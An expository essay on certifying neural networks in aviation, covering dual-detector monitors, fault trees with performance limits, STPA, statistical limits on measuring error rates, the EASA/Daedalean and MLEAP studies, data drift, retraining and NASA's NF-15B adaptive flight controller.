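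In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) added a second object detector to raise the sign reader from Level D to Level C. The new network, Faster R-CNN, runs alongside the original YOLOv2 and has a different structure. Different people developed the two networks in different programming languages, and the training pictures came from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware.

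A monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The researchers set the minimum overlap, measured as intersection over union, at 0.32 so that the output would be available more than 95% of the time. This limit is loose enough that the monitor accepts two boxes of the same size when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an intersection over union of 0.33.

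Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives beyond those of Level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final executable code. For the remaining five, they relied on the two-network design. These include identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements and achieving statement coverage, which a neural network cannot meet in any useful way. The independence of the two networks therefore has to make up for the loss of several other tools.

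The study measures how closely the networks agree, but it does not measure how often both are wrong about the same image. The monitor cannot distinguish a shared correct answer from a shared mistake. If neither network finds a sign, the monitor has no boxes to compare. The two sets of training pictures also follow the same list of data requirements, which covers three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. If that list omits an important condition, neither network may have learned to handle it.

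Common-cause analysis can still help here, but engineers need to extend it to check whether the networks share pictures, labels, a simulator or a description of the ODD. They should also check whether both networks started from weights that someone else had trained on the same public photographs. The most direct test is to run both networks on labelled pictures and count the errors they share.

### A fault tree with a performance limit

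Engineers also need a way to account for a single network's errors in the safety assessment. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an emergency braking system with a network that detects "no entry" signs. The analysis covers the alert to the crew but not the automatic braking. Since pilots watch for the signs anyway, a missing alert is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

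An earlier assessment of the system treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai corrects this, because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working. His fault tree includes insufficient performance by the network as a basic event alongside the hardware failures, whereas fault trees normally leave out software errors.

It may seem odd to give a failure probability to a network that always produces the same answer for the same image. The justification is that the images vary. Pai defines the probability of failure as

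P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of encountering image x, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose a network fails only when low sun reflects off a wet surface. If this affects 1% of the images at one airport and 5% at another, its failure probability is 0.01 at the first and 0.05 at the second, although the network is the same. An altimeter's failure rate can also depend on its surroundings, but the network's rate has no meaning at all without a description of the images it will receive.

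The fault tree allows the network to miss a sign at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation. To turn this into a requirement for single images, Pai uses the timing of the system. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network looks for signs from 85 metres away. Allowing three seconds for the pilot to react and about 20 metres for braking leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection. In this time the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Seven misses therefore mean no alert. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the misses are independent, then

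P(no alert) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. An ambitious safety target thus becomes a modest demand on the network, which may miss the sign in one image out of ten.

This result assumes that the images are independent, but 12 pictures of the same sign taken in 1.2 seconds are far from independent. Pai acknowledges this, but replies that he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic sequences of images. His requirements include both the limit for single images and the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

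Both limits are necessary. A network that misses all 12 images of one sign in ten, and never misses any other sign, would meet the requirement for single images exactly. But it would give no alert for 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate, and only a test of whole encounters would reveal this. The method leaves out false alarms and confusion between different signs, which Pai plans to add later.

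### Accidents without a broken part

Some safety engineers think that methods that start from broken parts were already inadequate for ordinary software, before machine learning. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 programs, later developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents arise from unsafe interactions as well as from broken parts, so a system can be dangerous even when every component does what its designers specified. In the 737 MAX accidents, for example, flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down, as it was designed to do.

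STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on this theory. The team first decides which losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of everything that controls the aircraft, including people, with the commands each controller gives and the information it receives. For each command, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe, then looks for situations that could lead to them. The table shows this analysis for a command to brake automatically during taxiing.

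| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The aircraft passes a "no entry" sign without braking |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The system brakes hard during the take-off run |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system brakes after the aircraft has entered the runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The system releases the brakes before the aircraft has stopped |

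STPA suits a neural network because it starts from the system's commands, which engineers can list, rather than from the network's parts. It also draws attention to the systems around the network. For example, the sign reader with automatic braking works only in taxiing mode, so a team would ask how the system determines that the aircraft is taxiing. If the system wrongly registers taxiing during take-off, a false sign detection could apply the brakes.

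Engineers who keep using fault trees can reply that STPA does not produce probabilities. The rule for large aeroplanes limits how often severe failure conditions may occur, so someone still has to estimate how often the network will miss a sign. A fault tree with a performance limit, like Pai's, can include that estimate. Adding to the older methods instead of abandoning them also has a precedent. In 1998, an industry working group advising the FAA warned that techniques for simpler systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones. The authorities and applicants supplemented those techniques with development assurance.

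The two approaches are compatible because STPA can identify dangerous events that belong in a fault tree, and the tree can then show how much each one matters. STAMP's criticism that the focus on broken parts is too narrow was valid even before machine learning arrived. But STPA, like FMEA, can show that missing a sign is dangerous without revealing that low sun on wet concrete will make the network miss it.

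### What engineers can list and keep independent

Engineers can list the ways a network's output can be wrong. For example, a sign detector can miss a sign, report one that isn't there, confuse two signs, give the wrong location for one or respond too late. Engineers can then assess how each error would affect the aircraft and enter it in a fault tree with a required maximum rate. To this extent, the problem with FMEA lies in the tool rather than the paradigm, and the performance limit is a workable replacement.

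Safety analysts cannot confidently list the conditions that cause a neural network's errors. A measured error rate reflects only the conditions in the test data, in the proportions found there. An unknown condition could affect many images in a row, and it could affect two networks at once.

Engineers can partly address a lack of independence by testing whole approaches instead of single frames, counting shared errors and varying the sources of the training data. The *Runway Sign Classifier* study did not measure shared errors, so it does not show how much protection its second network provides. If an authority treats a misread image as a failure, as in Pai's fault tree, the FAA's definition also applies. Unless the applicant could show that the two networks were independent, a catastrophe that required both to be wrong would then count as the result of a single failure.

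A shared weakness that appears on one approach in 1,000 may be acceptable in an advisory system whose failure is minor. If the failure is catastrophic and the aircraft makes about one approach per flight hour, the same weakness exceeds the limit by a factor of a million. Premise (B) therefore does not hold for a critical function that relies only on cameras and similar networks. A backup based on different physics would restore part of the premise. For example, a radio beam that guides the aircraft to the runway does not depend on sunlight, so engineers can explain why low sun would not make both systems fail.

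## Process rigour and measured error rates

Pai's fault tree includes a failure probability for a neural network alongside those for the hardware. Aviation engineers do not do this for ordinary software because, under premise (C), they control design errors through rigorous development and do not measure them as probabilities.

The authorities' scale pairs DAL A with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but this limit applies to the failure condition, not to errors in the code. The landing-gear team gave a failure rate for the altimeters but none for the program. Likewise, approval at Level A does not include a claim that the code fails once in a billion hours.

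### Why software has no failure rate

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper of 1993, explain that a program's failures can look random, even though its mistakes are there from the start, because the outside world supplies its inputs more or less at random. If each input has a probability p of producing a wrong output, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

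P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

A program could therefore have a failure rate, just as an altimeter does, but nobody can measure a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

Suppose engineers run a program for n hours and see no failure. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the probability of such a clean run is exp(−λn). With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

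exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would fly 90 million hours in its lifetime, 3% of that total.

Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to test a system, on average, before seeing one failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is about 1.14 million years if they test one copy, and still about 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once.

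Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if someone has no earlier opinion about a program, t hours of testing without a failure give them only about an even chance of another t hours without one. A year of clean testing therefore provides little evidence about the next thousand years. Littlewood later concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

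As a shortcut, engineers have tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and repair its mistakes. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In one of them, six repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Even if each program's trend continued perfectly, the last mistake that needed repair would be so rare that finding it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Running several versions of a program together does not help either, since the versions share errors and a century of testing might not be enough to show how many.

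Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the program handles ten inputs a second in service, testing to 10⁻⁹ takes 1.14 million years. If the program handles only one input a day, it takes about 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought the exception of little use for flight controls, which need at least ten inputs a second, and noted that testers must also know the right answer to every test. The cruise-altitude adviser comes closer to meeting both conditions than most functions, because the best altitude changes slowly and the conventional algorithm supplies the answers.

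For everything else, Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the reliability requirement and giving up on measuring reliability. Aviation chose the second option for software and relies on rigorous development instead. But their argument also applies to this approach, because no experiment of practical length could show that a particular way of developing software produces failure rates of 10⁻⁹. Confidence in Level A work therefore depends on engineering judgement and on the good service record that AVSI cites.

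### How machine learning brings the number back

Developers of trained models state an error rate. If a runway detector finds the runway in 99.5% of its test images, its measured error rate is 0.5%. An applicant who relies on this figure has to show how far it can be from the true error rate.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an answer that holds for any model and any error rate. Let p be the true error rate, p̂ the rate measured on n independent test cases, and ε a margin. Then

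P(p > p̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The formula is one-sided because only an underestimate of the error rate is dangerous. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, so n = ln 20 / (2ε²).

| Margin | Independent test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | About 15,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 1.5 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | About 150 million |

Each extra decimal place requires 100 times as many cases. The inequality overstates the number needed for very good models because it has to hold for bad ones too. If a network makes no errors, the 3/n rule applies, and 3,000 cases are enough to support an error rate below 0.1%. A single error raises the number needed to about 4,700.

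These calculations use a test set that the network has never seen. Researchers have also tried to predict the true error from the training data, which would avoid the cost of a large test set. The difference between the true error rate and the rate on the training data is called the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on it. The difficulty is that training picked this network because it did well on these examples. The bound has to allow for every other network that training might have picked. If there are M of them, the simplest bound is

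gap ≤ √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

The small ACAS Xu networks had about 13,000 parameters each. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and it would take about 1.4 billion training examples to bound the error rate at one percentage point above the rate on the training data. For the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, a million training images would give a bound of about 3,900 percentage points above the training error rate, which is useless because every network meets it. Mathematicians have found sharper bounds that take account of a network's structure, its weights or the way it was trained, but people have to try them to find out whether any is sharp enough for aviation.

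### When test cases do not match the flights

All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent and that testers draw them from the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet. Engineers call the second property representativeness.

Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 0.1% of images taken in clear air and 5% of those taken in haze. Only 1% of the test images contain haze, because the test crews preferred to fly on good days, but 10% of the images in service do.

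- The measured error rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.
- The error rate in service is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

With 1.5 million test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.25% on the error rate, less than half the real rate. Another 10 million images from good days would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

The engineers could measure the error rate separately on clear and hazy images and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. They would need to know that haze matters and have enough images of each condition. For a margin of one percentage point in each of the 15,625 combinations of conditions in the earlier example, they would need about 234 million images. The right weights can also change after approval, such as when an airline starts flying to a different region.

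Independent pictures are also hard to collect. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,600 in a two-minute approach, so 1.5 million pictures may come from only about 420 approaches. Pictures from the same approach are correlated, and if the engineers allow for this by counting each approach as one case, their margin grows from 0.1 to 6 percentage points.

### The EASA and Daedalean studies

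EASA investigated these questions with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software, in two joint projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020, and its main example was a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first project and reports on the second, which ended in May 2021.

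The landing study examined how well neural networks generalise, and how data quality, training and evaluation affect this. It sorted the known generalisation bounds into a grid. It also worked out how the landing system's safety assessment could use a guarantee about performance on unseen images, together with output filtering and in-flight monitoring. According to Aviation Today (2021), the study established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible.

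A guarantee holds only if the images in flight fit the distribution that engineers identified from the requirements during development. Cima and colleagues call this "an essential prerequisite", which is why they devote so much attention to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Without such a check, the landing system could continue to report a runway in conditions its guarantee does not cover.

The second project studied a network that detects other air traffic, and it also identified two ways that an initially valid guarantee can be lost. One is moving the network from the development computer to the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network so that it runs on smaller hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The aircraft then carries a slightly different network from the one they tested, so they have to show that it performs no worse.

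The other risk is reusing the same test set. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on it but want this carefully controlled, because it can invalidate the guarantee. If a team tests 100 versions and keeps the best, that version's score may be partly due to luck. Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this by counting each version as another chance to be wrong. For 100 versions, a margin of 0.1 percentage points then requires 3.8 million test cases instead of 1.5 million.

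Both studies analyse how an approval might work, but neither documents an actual approval. Daedalean also hoped to sell such systems. Stricter conditions did not serve the company's interest, so the studies are persuasive about the conditions a guarantee must meet, but they are weaker evidence that an applicant can meet them.

EASA nevertheless made such guarantees part of its guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that objective LM-04 in its concept papers calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA then needed to know whether applicants could produce them.

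### What MLEAP found in practice

Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the company Numalis worked for two years on the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical methods for meeting EASA's objectives. They published the results in May 2024. EASA managed the project, but the conclusions are the consortium's own.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, describe experiments on three aviation tasks:

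- Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong.
- Finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- Reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table with a neural network.

Some methods gave precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, which increased confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that certain measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a team that relied on them could choose the worse of two networks. It recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

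The bounds are therefore weakest for image networks, which are usually deep. Applicants need the bounds most for these networks, because image networks usually can't be checked by formal proof or against a reference algorithm. Moderately sized networks with a few numerical inputs are the easiest to check in these ways.

Data completeness and representativeness proved just as difficult to assess. Galibert and colleagues drew on over 80 publications to identify more than fifteen factors that influence them, and tested methods from research and industry on tables, images and speech. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors. The results were "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation, and the speech experiments produced nothing useful. The consortium still found the methods helpful for organising an assessment. It recommends deriving data requirements from the ODD before collecting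 the data, then using the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses in the data.

The 95% confidence obtained from Hoeffding's inequality holds only if the data set is representative. An expert's judgement that it is may well be right, but the inequality does not account for the possibility that it is wrong. An applicant who reports the confidence level without stating this condition makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

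The consortium confirmed that engineers can mostly verify only local robustness properties, except for models with few inputs. Statistical tests are easier to set up but can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Field trials treat the system as a black box and give less confidence, so the consortium suggests them for functions of low criticality. It recommends combining the methods to cover as many inputs as possible.

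Galibert and colleagues also ask what 95% accuracy means and how the errors are distributed. Suppose an inspection system examines 1,000 damaged spots, of which 900 are dents and 100 are lightning strikes, and finds 950 of them. If 40 of the 50 it misses are lightning strikes, it misses 40% of the lightning damage. Similarly, a transcription system with a 10% word error rate gets more than one word wrong, on average, in a 12-word instruction, which matters if the wrong word is an altitude but not if it is a greeting.

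After MLEAP, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, still calls it an open question how developers should achieve EASA's objectives, because EASA does not specify the tools and processes.

### Judging the model or the process

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard, ED-324, emphasises development processes over evaluation of the model that will fly. The FAA expects evidence that this model meets requirements for the six characteristics listed earlier. The table gives an invented example of each.

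| Characteristic | Possible requirement for a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | In 99% of test images, the outline lies within five pixels of the labelled one |
| Behaviour | The detector outlines the runway inside the ODD and gives no outline outside it |
| Expected error | No more than 0.5% of approaches lack a usable outline |
| Level of confidence | The true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence |
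| Sensitivity | Brightening an image by 10% moves the outline by at most two pixels |
| Data completeness | The data include every listed combination of light, weather and runway type |

A careful team can follow every step of a sound process and still produce a poor network. Reviewers cannot spot this by reading the weights, so measuring the network's error rate is the most direct check they have left.

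Defenders of the process-centred approach can reply that a measurement is reliable only if the team obtained it properly. If pictures from the same flight ended up in both the training and the test set, the score is too high, and an assessor can discover this only from the records of how the team collected and divided the data, not from the finished model. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, writes that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A rigorous process may also prevent errors that are too rare for any test to find, although nobody can measure how many.

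The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. EASA's definition of learning assurance requires the model to reach a specified level of performance, and its objectives require measured results on independent data. The FAA includes the completeness of the data among its six characteristics. The dispute is mainly about which kind of evidence an authority should give the most weight in its decision.

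Both approaches change premise (C). A DO-178C team may leave a known problem in a program, but it has to describe the problem and assess its effects. A model with an expected error of 0.5% makes mistakes that nobody has found or can describe, and the authority approves it knowing this. As in the landing-gear camera example, this changes the structure of the safety case, not just a tool.

### Are modest targets within reach?

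The functions that companies want approved first are at Levels C and D, which don't require proof of 10⁻⁹. The committee drafting ED-324 has limited its first release to these levels. The table applies the 3/n rule to all four levels.

| DAL | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one test system | Time with 100 test systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
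| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The reply succeeds at Level D. Pai's sign detector, for example, is allowed to miss an alert in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Engineers would need about 15,000 encounters with "no entry" signs without a missed alert to confirm this. An airline could record these on ordinary flights, though someone would have to check the recordings. The sample might still omit certain airports or seasons, but the consequences of a missed alert are minor.

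Level C is harder. Testing for 300,000 hours is enough only if the network is allowed the whole limit for the failure condition. If hardware failures take up half of that limit, the network has to run for 600,000 hours without a failure. One failure in the test raises the requirement by more than half. If the developers retrain the network to correct that failure, they must start again with a new model. They can replay the old recordings, but these are no longer an independent test because the developers used them to improve the model.

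The hours must also be representative. A condition that causes one failure in every 50,000 hours is enough to exceed the Level C limit, and it may occur at only a few airports. Engineers can collect enough recordings to detect it if they sample the whole range of operations. Statistical evidence at Level C is therefore conceivable but costly. It is also more than the authorities ask of ordinary software at the same level, for which they require no failure rate.

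Simulation can accumulate test hours faster than real flight, but the measured error rate would apply only to simulated flights. If 1,000 computers each simulated flights at ten times normal speed, they would complete the 30 million hours for Level B in about four months, although Level A would still take 34 years. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the simulator would have to include conditions that occur once in several million hours, show them realistically and produce them in the right proportion. No manufacturer has enough flight data to check this, so the claim about the network would depend on a simulator whose accuracy cannot be measured.

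At Levels A and B, an applicant can still succeed if a proof or a reference algorithm shows that the network behaves correctly over its whole range of inputs, because the argument then does not depend on an error rate. A runway detector has no such proof, and its developers could not measure the error rate they would have to claim at those levels. They could not rely on process rigour either, because no service record shows that a rigorous learning process keeps dangerous errors that rare.

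## Approval of systems that change

A measured error rate applies only to the model version and mix of conditions that were tested. Both can change during the decades an airliner stays in service.

Premise (D) is that the approved type design stays fixed until the authority approves it again. The type design is the full description of the aircraft and its software, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds has to match it. The evidence from development therefore applies to each aircraft in service.

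Before changing an approved design, engineers do an impact analysis to find out what the change could affect. For a new height limit in the landing-gear warning, the trace links lead to one requirement, one number in the code and a few tests. The engineers also repeat some older tests, called regression tests, to check that nothing else has stopped working. Tools can isolate the change and retest the affected functions automatically, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems.

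The same premise helps aviation learn from accidents. When investigators find a design mistake in one aircraft, they know that every other aircraft of that type has it too, and the same correction fixes them all.

### A fixed model in a changing world

A runway detector can become less accurate even if its model stays the same. An airport may repaint its markings, an airline may open routes to a dustier region, or a supplier may replace a discontinued camera. The inputs in service then become less like the training data, which engineers call data drift. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example when an airport turns an old runway into a taxiway.

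Ordinary software also depends on its surroundings. If a supplier replaces the radio altimeter in the landing-gear example, engineers compare the new device with the written requirements for units, range and accuracy. A new camera for a neural network can meet the requirements for resolution and frame rate and still produce slightly different colours or a sharper picture. There is no requirement for how large these differences can be, because nobody knows exactly which features of the picture the network uses. The impact analysis for a new camera must therefore include measuring the error rate again.

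The FAA expects developers of learned AI to consider from the start the conditions the product will meet over its whole life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle the problem through its continued operational safety programme, as it does for other designs. This works only if someone notices the change. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, recommends drift monitoring, in which operators continuously compare a model's inputs and outputs with a baseline from training.

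Pai's sign detector, which may miss an alert in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, shows how quickly this could work. Suppose a new style of sign raises the rate to 10⁻³. An aircraft that taxis eight times a day would miss an alert about once every four months, too rarely for any crew to recognise a trend. A fleet of 100 such aircraft would miss about eight in ten days, when the operator expected one or two. But crews may not report an alert that never sounded, so somebody has to compare the recordings with a map of the signs. The method also reveals a change only after several failures, so it suits an advisory function much better than one whose failure destroys the aircraft.

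Drift monitoring is a new tool for the established task of monitoring systems in service, and it does not change the approved design. The Witwatersrand paper finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

### Retraining

When an operator finds drift, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. Each retrained version needs its own safety assurance, and the FAA wants methods for this that are sufficient and proportionate to the revision. For ordinary software, engineers use an impact analysis to decide how much assurance is proportionate. They have no such guide for a retrained network, because training can change every weight at once.

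A runway detector with two weights shows the difficulty. It computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports a runway if h is positive. The input x₁ measures how parallel a shape's edges are, and x₂ measures how pale its surroundings are. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

| Picture | x₁, x₂ | h before retraining | h after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runway | 1, 0 | 1 (correct) | 1.5 (correct) |
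| Runway in snow | 1, 2 | −1 (missed) | 1.5 (correct) |
| Motorway through sand | 1, 3 | −2 (correct) | 1.5 (false alarm) |

To correct the miss in the snow, the engineers take one training step that adds half of each input to its weight, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0. The detector now finds the runway in the snow but also reports the motorway as a runway. Weights of 5 and −2 would classify all three pictures correctly, and training on all three might produce them. But the engineers would have to know to include the motorway picture when correcting the miss in the snow.

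An update can lower a network's average error rate and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version made 50 errors on 10,000 test pictures and the new one makes 40. The new version may have corrected 40 of the old errors and introduced 30 others. In ordinary software, when a test that used to pass now fails, there is usually a defect that the team must explain. For a network, the authority would have to decide whether correcting 40 errors justifies introducing 30 new ones, and whether any of the 30 is worse than those it replaces.

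The safest conclusion from the impact analysis is that the change may affect everything, so the whole test programme has to start again, with new data if the old test pictures influenced the retraining. This is expensive and discourages small corrections, but premise (D) still holds because the aircraft carries a fixed version that the authority has approved.

### Investigating an error

An investigator can often explain a conventional software error in one sentence, such as "the programmer typed 'or' where the requirement called for 'and'". That sentence gives the correction and suggests where to look for similar mistakes. But the FAA notes that a trained model's internal dynamics have no explanation beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

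Investigators can still reproduce the error exactly if they have the installed version of a deterministic network and the image it received. Recording every image takes a lot of storage, since a colour camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes of raw data a second, or 22 gigabytes in a two-minute approach. Ordinary video compression would reduce this, but it alters the pixels, and even small changes can affect a network's output. The recorder should therefore also store the network's outputs, so that investigators can check the replay against them.

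With a faithful replay, investigators can edit the glare out of a picture and run the detector again. If it then finds the runway, the glare contributed to the miss. They can also compute a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a very small change would affect the output most. Such a map might show that the network was responding to mown grass beside the runway, but it can miss the effects of larger changes. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 1) has a slope of zero at x = 0.5, so the map would show x as irrelevant, although raising x to 2 would change the output from 0 to 1.

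These methods can identify the conditions in which a network fails, but rarely a mistake that an engineer can remove. The manufacturer can add pictures of low sun on wet concrete to the training data, retrain the network and show that the failure has become rarer, but it cannot show that the cause is gone.

Other manufacturers can still benefit from the finding, because a standard could require, after an accident, that every runway detector's data include low sun on wet concrete. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) argues that approval by standards works well in conservative fields because the standards incorporate lessons from earlier systems. Rushby expects it to work less well where innovation outpaces experience, which may happen if developers replace their models every few months.

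### A fighter that learned in flight

Some flight controllers already change their behaviour in the air. With gain scheduling, a controller reacts more or less strongly depending on speed and altitude, according to a table that engineers fixed in advance. They can check every entry, so premise (D) holds. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that controllers with learning algorithms had not reached commercial service despite five decades of research on adaptive control, and attributes this to the certification process.

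The argument for controllers that adapt in flight is that an aircraft's behaviour can change. In 1984 a B-1A bomber crashed after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system. A controller that adjusted to the new behaviour might have saved it.

NASA tested this idea in its Intelligent Flight Control System project on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing). The first-generation system started from networks that engineers had trained on the ground. According to a NASA fact sheet, it was meant to map how a simulated failure changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and pass that information to the flight controls.

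The second generation, which flew in early 2006, did not try to identify what had gone wrong. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it worked. A reference model specified how the aircraft should respond to the stick. The controller then calculated the necessary surface positions u from a simple description of the aircraft:

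u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax)

Here x is the aircraft's present motion, ẋ_c is the acceleration the controller commands, and A and B are tables of numbers that describe the undamaged aircraft. If a control surface jams, B is wrong, and so is the aircraft's response. Three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections. Each computed a weighted sum of its inputs, and together they had only 23 weights.

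The weights changed in flight according to the rule

dW/dt = −G(U_err B_a + L|U_err|W)

where U_err is the error in the response, B_a is the input belonging to the weight W, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit. The computer applied this rule every 0.0125 seconds. With invented values of G = 0.5, B_a = 1, L = 0 and a steady error of −0.2, a weight would rise by 0.00125 at each step and by 0.1 in a second.

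The engineers added dead zones to stop the networks from learning from trivial errors. A weight changed only if the error exceeded 120% of the largest errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres without a failure. The engineers also limited the size of the weights, and safety monitors could disengage the system.

### A jammed tail surface

In the first test, the software held the left stabilator still. The two stabilators are moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one fixed, pulling the stick back produced half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft faster than it pitched.

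Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Both gave the intact aircraft a 2 on the task of holding position precisely. The table shows their ratings for the same task with the stabilator fixed in place.

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
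|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for steady flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The engineers had expected the failure to make the aircraft much harder to fly, leaving plenty for the networks to improve. But Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 on his second attempt without help from the networks. The pilots had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally.

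Adaptation sometimes helped. In one of Pilot A's flights, it made the aircraft respond faster in pitch and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. Pilot B, however, twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of sync and reinforce each other.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to two weights. One fed roll commands into the pitch network, which reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. The other was in the roll network, and calculations showed that changing it from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored a normal response. It did not change because formation flying mainly exercises pitch, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

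This is a better explanation than investigators can expect for most networks. The engineers had recorded the weights, and there were few enough to change one at a time in a model of the aircraft. Storing 23 weights 80 times a second takes about seven kilobytes a second. Doing the same for a network the size of VGG-16 would take about 44 gigabytes a second, and a single weight would probably not mean anything on its own.

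### Better margins, restless weights

In the second test, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how much weaker the controller's reactions could become before the aircraft went out of control. The table converts his figures from decibels. The canard setting is normally 1, and more negative values are more destabilising.

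| Canard setting | Tolerable loss of control strength, no adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

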